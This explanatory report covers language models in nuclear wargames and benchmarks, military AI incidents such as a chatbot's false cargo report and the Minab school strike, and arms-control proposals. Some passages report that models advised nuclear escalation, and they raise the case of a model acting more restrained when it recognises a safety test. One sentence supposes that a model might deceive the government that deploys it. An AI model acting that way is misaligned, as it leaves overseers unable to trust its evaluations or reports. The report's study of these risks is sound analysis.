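The models' advice also varied with the country asking for it. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when that country was North Korea, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. GLM's share ranged from under 10 per cent for Israel to 55 per cent for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. A quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its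 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But if the same tendency affected intelligence work, which the benchmark doesn't test, it could make an ambiguous North Korean move look more like preparation for a nuclear attack.

### Can an officer rely on one answer?

Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. DeepSeek did so on 42 per cent. Two officers could therefore ask the same software the same question and bring their commander opposite advice.

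An officer who already favoured a nuclear threat could also keep asking until the model's output recommended one. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of producing that answer, five attempts will produce it at least once about two times in three. Requiring staff to save every answer, not only the one they use, would make this easier to catch.

Consistency isn't the same as caution, though. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

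### Why do the two studies look so different?

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached 450 in every deadline game but recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 benchmark answers.

Part of the general difference comes from counting games rather than choices. A typical game in Payne's study involved about 30 choices. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching 450, 96 per cent of games would reach it at least once. The actual share of games was close to this, and the LessWrong post puts the share of such choices at no more than 11 per cent for any model. Even with a 1 per cent chance per choice, about a quarter of games would reach 450. A low rate on single questions is therefore less reassuring if staff consult a model throughout a long crisis.

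However, counting can't explain the whole gap for GPT-5.2. The benchmark had no opponent, score or final turn, and the model played an adviser rather than a leader. Any of these differences could have made GPT-5.2 more cautious. Alarming language alone had much less effect than Payne's deadlines. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic strike, GPT-5.2's rate of recommending nuclear threats or use rose only from 13 to 17 per cent. DeepSeek had the largest increase, about 8 percentage points.

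Other changes in wording can matter more. Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated non-nuclear dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when their instructions emphasised coercion, and emphasising norms greatly reduced escalation. A military could write instructions that make a model more careful, but an impatient planner could just as easily write ones that make it escalate more.

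### What if a model recognises a game?

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested whether the models treated their scenarios as real, though GPT-5.2's remark about a "victory metric" suggests that it was at least keeping track of a score. A model that recognises that it is in a strategy game may play to win and look more dangerous than it would be in a real crisis. If it recognises a safety test instead, it may look more restrained than it is, a problem that also affects military acceptance tests (see the later section on checking AI).

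Human players also know that a war game isn't real, and some groups used nuclear weapons in the war games on hacking described in the previous section. They did so far less often than the models in Payne's games, but the rules were too different for a fair comparison.

For the same reason, Payne's study, which had no human players, cannot show that AI is more warlike than people. Even so, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says a newspaper headline was accurate in calling AI models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts".

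The benchmark also lacks human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues say experts disagree so much that a human baseline would need a wide range of people, which they recommend for future work. It would also help to know how often experts contradict themselves, since a model that gives the same answer 43 per cent of the time might be no less consistent than a human.

Existing comparisons with humans are mixed. The experts in Lamparth's study played a game without nuclear options. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both people and models chose more severe actions in the second round of geopolitical simulations than in the first. Gemini and Claude escalated most sharply, ChatGPT was fairly stable, and the human participants were in between.

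### From playing a leader to advising one

AI Frontiers argues that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice blindly. This is a good reason not to treat Payne's games as forecasts. Panda and Reddie also argue that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

A military whose staff use language models needs evidence about how those models behave. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, agrees that "no one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT" and says he is partly concerned about models that support human decisions. He also warns, according to TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, that commanders may rely on AI more when they have very little time. GPT-5.2 was least restrained in games with a deadline, so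 leaders might rely on a model most when its advice is worst.

A model can also influence a leader who doesn't follow its advice. Staff officers usually prepare several courses of action, and a model could affect which ones reach the leader and how reasonable each looks. A nuclear threat that no officer would have suggested might appear as the middle option of five. A model might also suggest a way to de-escalate that a frightened staff had missed. The studies don't measure either effect.

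A buyer's choice of supplier can affect how often the software suggests nuclear threats. In the benchmark, GLM suggested them almost three times as often as ERNIE, though both come from Chinese developers. Jensen and colleagues warn against using their results to decide which model to buy, because a military would add its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change a model's behaviour. An update from the supplier could also change it.

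A more direct test would put human teams through the same crisis, give only some of them a model's advice and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models work together, including whether the models' tendencies change the final decision. Without such tests of the systems its staff use, a military can't know whether those systems make a nuclear crisis safer or more dangerous.

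## What has gone wrong when AI was used in real operations?

Anonymous sources told CNN that in spring 2026 a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, an American missile hit an Iranian school. Preliminary findings attribute that strike to outdated target data but don't establish whether AI helped to select the school.

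### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the ship incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (its list of goods). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

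The analyst missed the mistake and used AI a second time, to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found the error and called off the boarding.

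The analyst missed the error, as did anyone else who may have reviewed the report before it circulated. The second use of AI added no evidence but made the error harder to catch. Schuler (2026) explains in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like conventional intelligence. Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, had warned in 2025 that AI might create "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders (Shanahan). The disclosure rule he proposed for nuclear assessments would have helped here, because a line saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have shown readers what to check first.

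Sending up aircraft before the checking was finished wasn't necessarily reckless, since a ship can sail away in the meantime. If the late check was a required step, the military's procedures worked, though only just. If it happened only because one sceptical officer asked a question, the next false report might get through. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, but the details aren't public.

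### What is still unknown about the ship

The public account rests on four anonymous CNN sources, and Schuler attributes the detail about armed personnel to only two of them. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the information about the cargo, responded to CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). China's state-run Global Times quoted analysts rather than officials in its coverage (Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

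It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or one developed for the government, though a former senior official said that the government's internal tools are not necessarily fundamentally different from commercial products (Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026)).

The kind of mistake is also uncertain. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made something up, but it may instead have misjudged a real item. Many industrial pumps and valves have both civilian and nuclear uses, and a human analyst could also confuse them. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest would have exposed an invented cargo, but the analyst would have needed an expert on nuclear equipment to catch a misjudged item.

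### Could the boarding have started a war?

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That probably overstates how close war was. A boarding would very likely have caused a serious diplomatic crisis. But for a war to follow, the crew would have had to resist or a Chinese warship would have had to intervene, people would probably have had to die, and both governments would have had to refuse to back down.

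Earlier incidents ended without fighting. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American intelligence made the mistake without using a chatbot. China protested, inspectors in Saudi Arabia found no such ingredients, and the ship continued its voyage. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, by the blogger Brittiney V (2026), cites a Wall Street Journal report that American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in late 2025 and seized Chinese-made parts that officials believed were going to Iran's missile programme. They then let the ship continue, according to the report.

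The spring operation would have been more dangerous than either, because the United States was already at war in the region and armed troops would have boarded a Chinese ship, acting on a false accusation. Nuclear use would still have been many steps away. The main nuclear risk was that a stand-off at sea would have made officials in both countries more afraid of an attack, and so more likely to believe a false alarm from their warning systems.

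### How Maven worked in the Iran war

The analyst's chatbot was apparently a general tool. The American military relied on the Maven Smart System to choose targets. Maven began as software for analysing drone video. Katrina Manson, who has written a book about it, told the Carnegie Endowment that a colonel on the project wanted a digital map of the whole battlefield with AI built in, an idea that was controversial within the team.

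By 2026 Maven's main functions were generating possible targets, matching them with weapons and assessing the damage after a strike, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. Some of its parts are specialised AI models that, for example, detect objects in satellite images.

Defense One also relays an account of the American targeting process by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. First a commander asks for options. Intelligence staff then build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches the targets with available weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners turn the results into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for individual units. Maven can speed up several of these steps, but Pentagon policy requires people to select every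 target.

Suppose Maven detects vehicles beside a building, finds the building listed as a barracks in a military database, and suggests a missile that can reach it. If the building is now a clinic, the strike would hit a clinic even if the software had detected the vehicles correctly and chosen a suitable missile.

Sources disagree about Claude's role in Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Defense One, relying on Joshi, says that Claude did not recommend targets directly but made it easier for staff to use Maven's other parts, many of which are older than any large language model. The two accounts may describe the same thing, since some people would say that Claude had suggested the targets if an officer asked it for a list and it compiled one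 from other models' results. A later section covers the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its systems.

### The strike on the school in Minab

A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school, which was in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. Defense One reports 175 dead, while The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed. These figures may be compatible, since the second counts only children.

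The building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door. According to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, a fence had separated it from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. American records still listed it as a naval facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the target database, apparently missed the change.

The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that in 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times after its use changed, but nobody corrected the record.

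The military used images that were seven years old, according to the New York Times. They would therefore date from about 2019, several years after the fence went up. If both dates are right, the fence should have been visible in the images, so their age can't fully explain the mistake. Someone may have looked at the images and trusted the label.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and GAO, the congressional auditor, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. The problem extends beyond Iran. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

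American commanders had another chance to catch the error through "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting. Shanahan told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work.

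### What part did AI play in the school strike?

The known errors at Minab could have happened without AI. People had mislabelled the school years before anyone added Claude to Maven, and the analyst's note went missing because of how the government had arranged its databases. AI may still have played a part, since Maven uses military databases to find targets and could have listed the school because of the false record. The preliminary findings don't show whether this happened.

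Defense One argues that AI contributed by letting the military select targets faster than staff could verify them. A Wall Street Journal report gives this some support. It says American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, and it warns that oversight of lethal decisions is underfunded. Even if 99.9 per cent of 3,000 target records were correct, three would be wrong, and any of those could be a school.

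But the building's history makes speed a less convincing explanation. Staff had looked at it several times over the years, presumably with more time than they had during the war, without changing its label. A slower campaign using the same database might have hit the school too. To judge the effect of speed, investigators would need to know how long staff spent on this target before the war and whether Maven changed that.

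Better software might even have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious records for a person to examine. A program could check thousands of sites quickly, which human staff can't do. But public maps can also be out of date, and a government at war might label a barracks as a school. Staff would still need time to re-examine the flagged buildings.

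### What commanders say about AI

Commanders mostly describe AI as a way to save time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said his planners could do hours or days of work in seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that during the Iran war his troops used AI "bots" to convert top secret intelligence to the lower secret classification within seconds, so they could share it with drone operators (AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026)). Getting a warning sooner may help drone operators avoid a mistake as well as strike faster, but a careless conversion could reveal a secret source or leave out an important doubt.

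The best outside evidence is a case study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using AI, could target artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times with 2,000 fewer people. Neither this finding nor Cooper's and Conley's statements measure how often the targets were right, and both officers have reason to present their commands' work favourably.

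When AI saves time, it can increase the total number of mistakes even if each piece of work is more accurate, because people produce more work. Suppose an office writes 100 reports a month and two of them contain a serious error. If AI halves the error rate but lets the office write 1,000 reports a month, ten will contain a serious error, with no more senior officers to catch them than before.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, has urged more caution than his political superiors usually do. He told a conference in May 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He can imagine AI choosing targets one day, but said people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". The analyst in the ship incident worked for his command, but the incident was not public when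 he spoke, and he may not have been referring to it.

Other officials at the same conference described AI as a help with routine work. Melissa Johnson, the command's head of acquisition, said it should reduce "the cognitive workload on mundane tasks". But putting a finding into a standard format is a mundane task, and that step made the false report about the ship look authoritative. A military therefore needs to consider more than whether a task is clerical or lethal when it decides how carefully to check AI.

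Helen Toner, who heads the Georgetown centre, thinks the public underestimates how cautious the American military is with new technology. She says commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes not hitting the wrong target. Officials' decision to cancel the boarding partly supports her view. The school strike suggests that wanting to avoid mistakes isn't enough when the checks depend on a neglected database and a shrinking profession.

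### Which failures could a supplier have prevented?

The main cause in the ship case was new software that produced a false finding, while in the school case it was an old record that was already false before the war started.

| Kind of failure | Chinese ship | School in Minab | What a supplier could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | None established | Make errors rarer and show the evidence for each conclusion |
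| User error | The analyst passed on a false answer | Reviewers left the wrong label in place | Mark AI-written text and old records clearly |
| Bad data | Not known | The target database listed a school as a naval facility | Warn of old or conflicting records, if it can see them |
| Organisational haste | The decisive check came after aircraft had taken off | Possible, but not established | Very little |

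The model error in the ship case is the failure a supplier could have done most to prevent. Its developers could have trained the chatbot to say that a manifest doesn't show whether a part is for nuclear use, or to quote the exact line and intercept behind its answer. Neither would have guaranteed a correct report, because automation bias may lead an analyst who is short of time not to open the evidence. If the government built the chatbot itself, there may have been no private supplier to blame, although a government tool based on a commercial model could have inherited that model's weaknesses.

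A supplier also can't easily detect this kind of mistake from outside. Schuler reports that Anthropic caught an Iran-linked user who was using Claude to track American warships. That user was collecting material for attacks, whereas an analyst asking about a ship's cargo is doing ordinary work, and the question would not have looked suspicious.

At Minab, a supplier could have helped by making Maven display the age of every target record and by linking Maven to the tool that held the analyst's note. Both changes would have required the government's permission and access to its databases. The Pentagon had known for years that the databases were poor, so it can't reasonably place most of the blame on a software company. But a company that sells faster targeting still has a duty to tell its customer that the system will also process old records faster.

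Neither case provides evidence that a supplier misled the military about its product, so they are little evidence that companies oversell AI. They are much stronger evidence that the military's own checks are weak. The Pentagon's principles require its AI to be traceable and reliable, but according to CNN's reporting, summarised by Schuler, different organisations follow different safety procedures and share no standard for verifying AI output.

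Tian Feng, a former head of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that analysts should keep to the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. The Pentagon could apply this by requiring a second source, independent of any chatbot, before its forces board another nuclear power's ship. The check might take an hour when the ship is days from port, and it would not depend on which company's model the analyst had used.

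## What agreements could slow the competition?

No agreement limits how much military AI the nuclear powers can build or buy. Seven of the nine have said that people should control nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. These steps could prevent some accidents and misunderstandings, but they won't do much to slow the competition. Slowing it would take limits that each side could verify, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that for software.

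### Who has promised human control?

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The table lists similar statements by other nuclear powers, taken from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Joint paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
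| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| United States | National report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) |
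| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it |
| Israel, North Korea | None listed | None listed |

The 2022 joint paper and the 2026 American report go furthest because they cover "informing" a decision, which would include early warning and intelligence. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, points out that the statement doesn't cover the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command. Russia's sentence describes what Russia says it already does, so it is barely a promise. Russia also opposes including the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly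 define it.

Congress has written a version of the principle into American law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision on nuclear use. This wording on execution is narrower than the 2022 paper, because it doesn't cover an AI-written assessment that persuades the president to give the order.

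Critics think governments give up very little by making these promises. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit", since leaders were never likely to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers explains that in China only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a nuclear launch. Such promises can still be useful, because an officer who objects to an automation plan can cite them, and a government that changed its mind would have to do so in secret or admit it.

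Support for broader rules seems to be falling. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, while China abstained. Only 35 of the 85 countries involved signed its successor, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

### What did Washington and Beijing agree in 2026?

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. More details emerged after Xi visited Washington in September.

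The White House and Chinese written accounts of the September meeting nearly match. Both announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and says both sides agreed to use it. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), instead refers to "AI" throughout. It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

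The accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are much harder to compare. The American version comes mainly from a television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He later said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would require human involvement when a drone chooses which tank to hit, while the second would let the drone choose alone if a general had approved the campaign.

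China said that it and the United States should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). That wording could also cover civilian AI, and it doesn't specify who must approve a strike. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. He also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

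No written statement released after the talks included the agreement that Bessent described (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). If either country fielded a weapon that seemed to break the agreement, the other would have no written terms to cite. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could put the agreement in writing then.

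### Why is software harder to check than missiles?

The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that nuclear inspections work because independent experts can confirm physical measurements, and that AI has no equivalent. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads.

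Agreements to limit military AI are hard to verify, partly because software can be copied. Inspectors can watch a country destroy a missile, but a country that deletes a targeting program may have kept a copy. Limits on what a weapon may do without human approval are also hard to check. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can be physically identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step from a whole fleet overnight.

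Civilian and military uses of AI also overlap. Software that finds lorries in satellite images could help a delivery company or someone hunting for mobile missiles. Fujimoto and Benz compare this overlap with the situation under the Biological Weapons Convention. Biological research with civilian uses is spread across many governments, companies and laboratories, and decades of negotiation have not produced a formal system for verifying the treaty. Fujimoto and Benz expect limits on military AI to be even harder to verify.

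Inspections can reveal secrets. Officials can cover a warhead to hide its design while inspectors count it. But to judge whether software that warns of an attack is safe, inspectors would have to see how it responds to different signals, and their government could use that knowledge to fool it. Even full access might not be enough to settle whether the software is safe, because researchers still can't explain a large model's behaviour well enough to convince all the experts.

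Perry World House thinks people often overstate two other obstacles. AI changes quickly, but militaries absorb it slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. Because companies developed much of the technology for civilian customers, some of the standards and tests for it are already public, and negotiators could refer to them without exposing a secret programme. The first point is weaker now that Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release, although giving staff a new chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a warning system around a new model.

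For now, most proposals are for confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more open with each other without capping their forces. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, counts the September agreement as one because it has no means of enforcement or verification. Perry World House doubts that Cold War treaties can be adapted for three large nuclear powers. It sees more hope for cooperation on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons, because worry about AI has created some momentum. It has started a project to find measures that Beijing, Washington and other nuclear powers might accept, but has not yet settled on any.

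### Promises of human control

A promise to keep humans in control could discourage a government from building a fully automatic launch system, but it would do much less to stop bad information from reaching the person in charge.

The easiest way to cheat on a rule requiring human approval is to make the approval a formality. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a human "in the loop" has to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop an attack, but the weapon can start one without approval. A government could describe the second arrangement as the first, or give an officer ten seconds to approve a decision that needs ten minutes. An outsider would find either hard to detect.

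Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the term for different amounts of automation. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution each set out proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which grew out of a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A good definition of meaningful human control might set a minimum time for an officer's decision and require that the officer can see the original sensor readings.

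The Arms Control Association would go further and seek a formal, ideally binding, commitment from the major nuclear powers. It also suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks in command systems that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear use. A country could secretly remove its firebreak, but it would have good reason not to, because the firebreak also protects the country from its own software.

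### Reporting incidents

Reporting incidents is meant to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Jiang gives the example of defensive software that responds automatically to suspicious activity on a network. Another country might think the response was an attack and retaliate before anyone knew what had happened. A dedicated military hotline would let a government quickly say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

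In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests a more regular arrangement, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement, for the two militaries to share information about the machine-learning systems they deploy. This could be more useful than a hotline alone, because officers would already know each other and have some idea of how the other side's systems normally behave.

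A government can defeat either arrangement by staying silent. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says Chinese officials won't talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An exchange between two automated cyber systems could be over in minutes, before officials were ready to talk.

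A government might also lie and call a deliberate attack an accident. Suppose a country thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If its rival would claim an accident nine times in ten in either case, the claim is worthless as evidence. But suppose the rival also shuts the operation down at once, which it would do nine times in ten after an accident and one time in ten during an attack. The chance that the intrusion was an accident then rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Agreed steps for stopping an operation would therefore make a hotline much more useful.

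The people involved may not know that an incident involves AI. When American forces prepared to board the Chinese ship, their commanders thought they were acting on ordinary intelligence, so they would have had no reason to use a channel for AI incidents. Even after officials find an error, Fujimoto and Benz point out, their government may be unable to explain convincingly why its AI failed or to guarantee that it won't fail again.

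### Bans on particular uses

Sisson and Jiang both want special protection for nuclear command systems. Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit rules that AI may never decide by itself whether to use nuclear weapons, or attack nuclear command systems without a person's approval. Jiang would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

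Such bans could prevent a malfunctioning program from starting a nuclear crisis. They are also somewhat easier to check than bans on owning software, because the victim may detect an attack. But the victim probably couldn't tell whether a person had ordered it. A country that had let its software choose the target could claim that an officer had approved the attack, and that lie would make matters worse by making an accident look deliberate. The country could also claim that it was only spying.

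A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command systems would be easier to monitor, because it wouldn't matter who or what had started the attack, but it would be much harder to negotiate. A military that hopes to limit the damage from a nuclear war may want to keep the option to disrupt its enemy's launch orders. And since some satellites and radars serve both nuclear and conventional forces, the two sides would first have to agree which systems were protected, and might have to reveal what those systems do.

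### Technical verification

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to develop ways for several countries to inspect military AI together. Governments would first agree on which parts inspectors could see, such as a model's code, training data, logs or weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Methods that protect privacy might then let inspectors confirm one fact about a system without seeing the rest of it.

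Another proposal is to limit the computing power used for military AI and monitor it with tamper-resistant equipment. Chips and data centres are physical, so this would make AI more like the things inspectors already know how to measure. It could also make a large training programme harder to hide. However, a country could train a model in a civilian data centre and hand it to the army, or adapt a finished commercial model, which takes far less computing power.

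The limit would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a model within the limit could do what would have taken 32 times the limit at the start. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that their idea depends on an untested hypothesis, that computing power is more closely linked to risk in military AI than in AI generally. The hypothesis seems doubtful for drones, since software that recognises a tank can run on a small chip. It is more plausible for the large models that help staff with planning.

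Their other proposals are for research into how adversaries can keep cooperating and how to tell when people have lost real control. Research on loss of control could strengthen the promises of human control. If records from exercises showed officers approving nearly every recommendation within seconds, a military would know that its human check had become a formality, and it could act on that without showing the records to others.

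A language model might deceive the government that deploys it, which is a serious problem for agreements about how a model will behave. But a government can still keep a promise not to connect any model to its launch system. Fujimoto and Benz therefore go too far when they write that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if militaries deployed today's language models.

### Does restraint help a rival?

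Many officials believe that restraint would give their rival an advantage. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Lonergan reports, and China argues that AI safety shouldn't become a pretext for restricting its access to technology. Fujimoto and Benz describe two further objections: openness can reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit, and an agreement can make war more likely if it upsets a balance of power that was keeping the peace. Cheating makes these problems worse because the country that keeps its word falls behind.

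Some limits help a country whatever its rival does. Suppose a country with submarines hidden at sea could retaliate after 95 per cent of surprise attacks. An automatic launch system would raise this to 97 per cent, but would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake. If the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, the system is 500 times as likely to launch by mistake as to enable retaliation that would otherwise have failed. The country should not build it even if its rival has one.

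*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends this kind of self-imposed limit because international restrictions on AI are hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz add that each country may benefit if its enemy keeps people in charge, since a fully autonomous enemy could be more dangerous than a human one. A government might therefore want to share advice on preventing accidental launches even with a rival it doesn't trust.

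A country with a weak nuclear force might reasonably fear that a promise of human control would leave it defenceless. It might put the yearly chance of a surprise attack at 1 in 100, and of a mistaken launch by an automated system at 1 in 1,000. If automation would raise its chance of retaliating after an attack from 20 to 90 per cent, the system is seven times as likely to make retaliation possible as to launch by mistake. An American commitment not to attack the country's command systems might do more to keep people in charge there than another declaration about AI.

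Self-interest also does little to limit autonomous drones in conventional war. A drone that needs an operator's approval may be useless when the enemy jams its radio link, so an army could lose battles if it gave up autonomous drones and its enemy did not. Neither side is likely to give them up without a way to check that the other has done the same, and drones are among the hardest military AI systems to check.

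## Which companies build military AI, and how are they paid?

Palantir and Anduril hold the largest recent American agreements for military AI, which cap spending at $10 billion and $20 billion respectively. In the 2025 fiscal year, according to Toh and Ayoub, Palantir made $903 million from defence contracts and Anduril $912 million, while Lockheed Martin made $76 billion. The known contracts of general AI laboratories such as OpenAI are smaller, but the military is putting their models on its most secret networks.

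### Why don't militaries build their own AI?

Most leading AI researchers work for companies, which can usually offer more pay and computing power than governments can. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO 2025) announced contracts with four laboratories and said it wanted their "talent" as well as their technology. Under Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon also plans to draw on the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that private investors are putting into AI, which is far more than the Pentagon's own AI research budget for 2020.

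The military was in a stronger position when it paid for much of the early research behind Silicon Valley, including the foundations of the internet. Technology companies then found far larger civilian markets. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist, as saying the department was "not even an important minority buyer." American law requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before it develops its own, and Palantir used that law in 2016 to sue for a chance at an Army contract.

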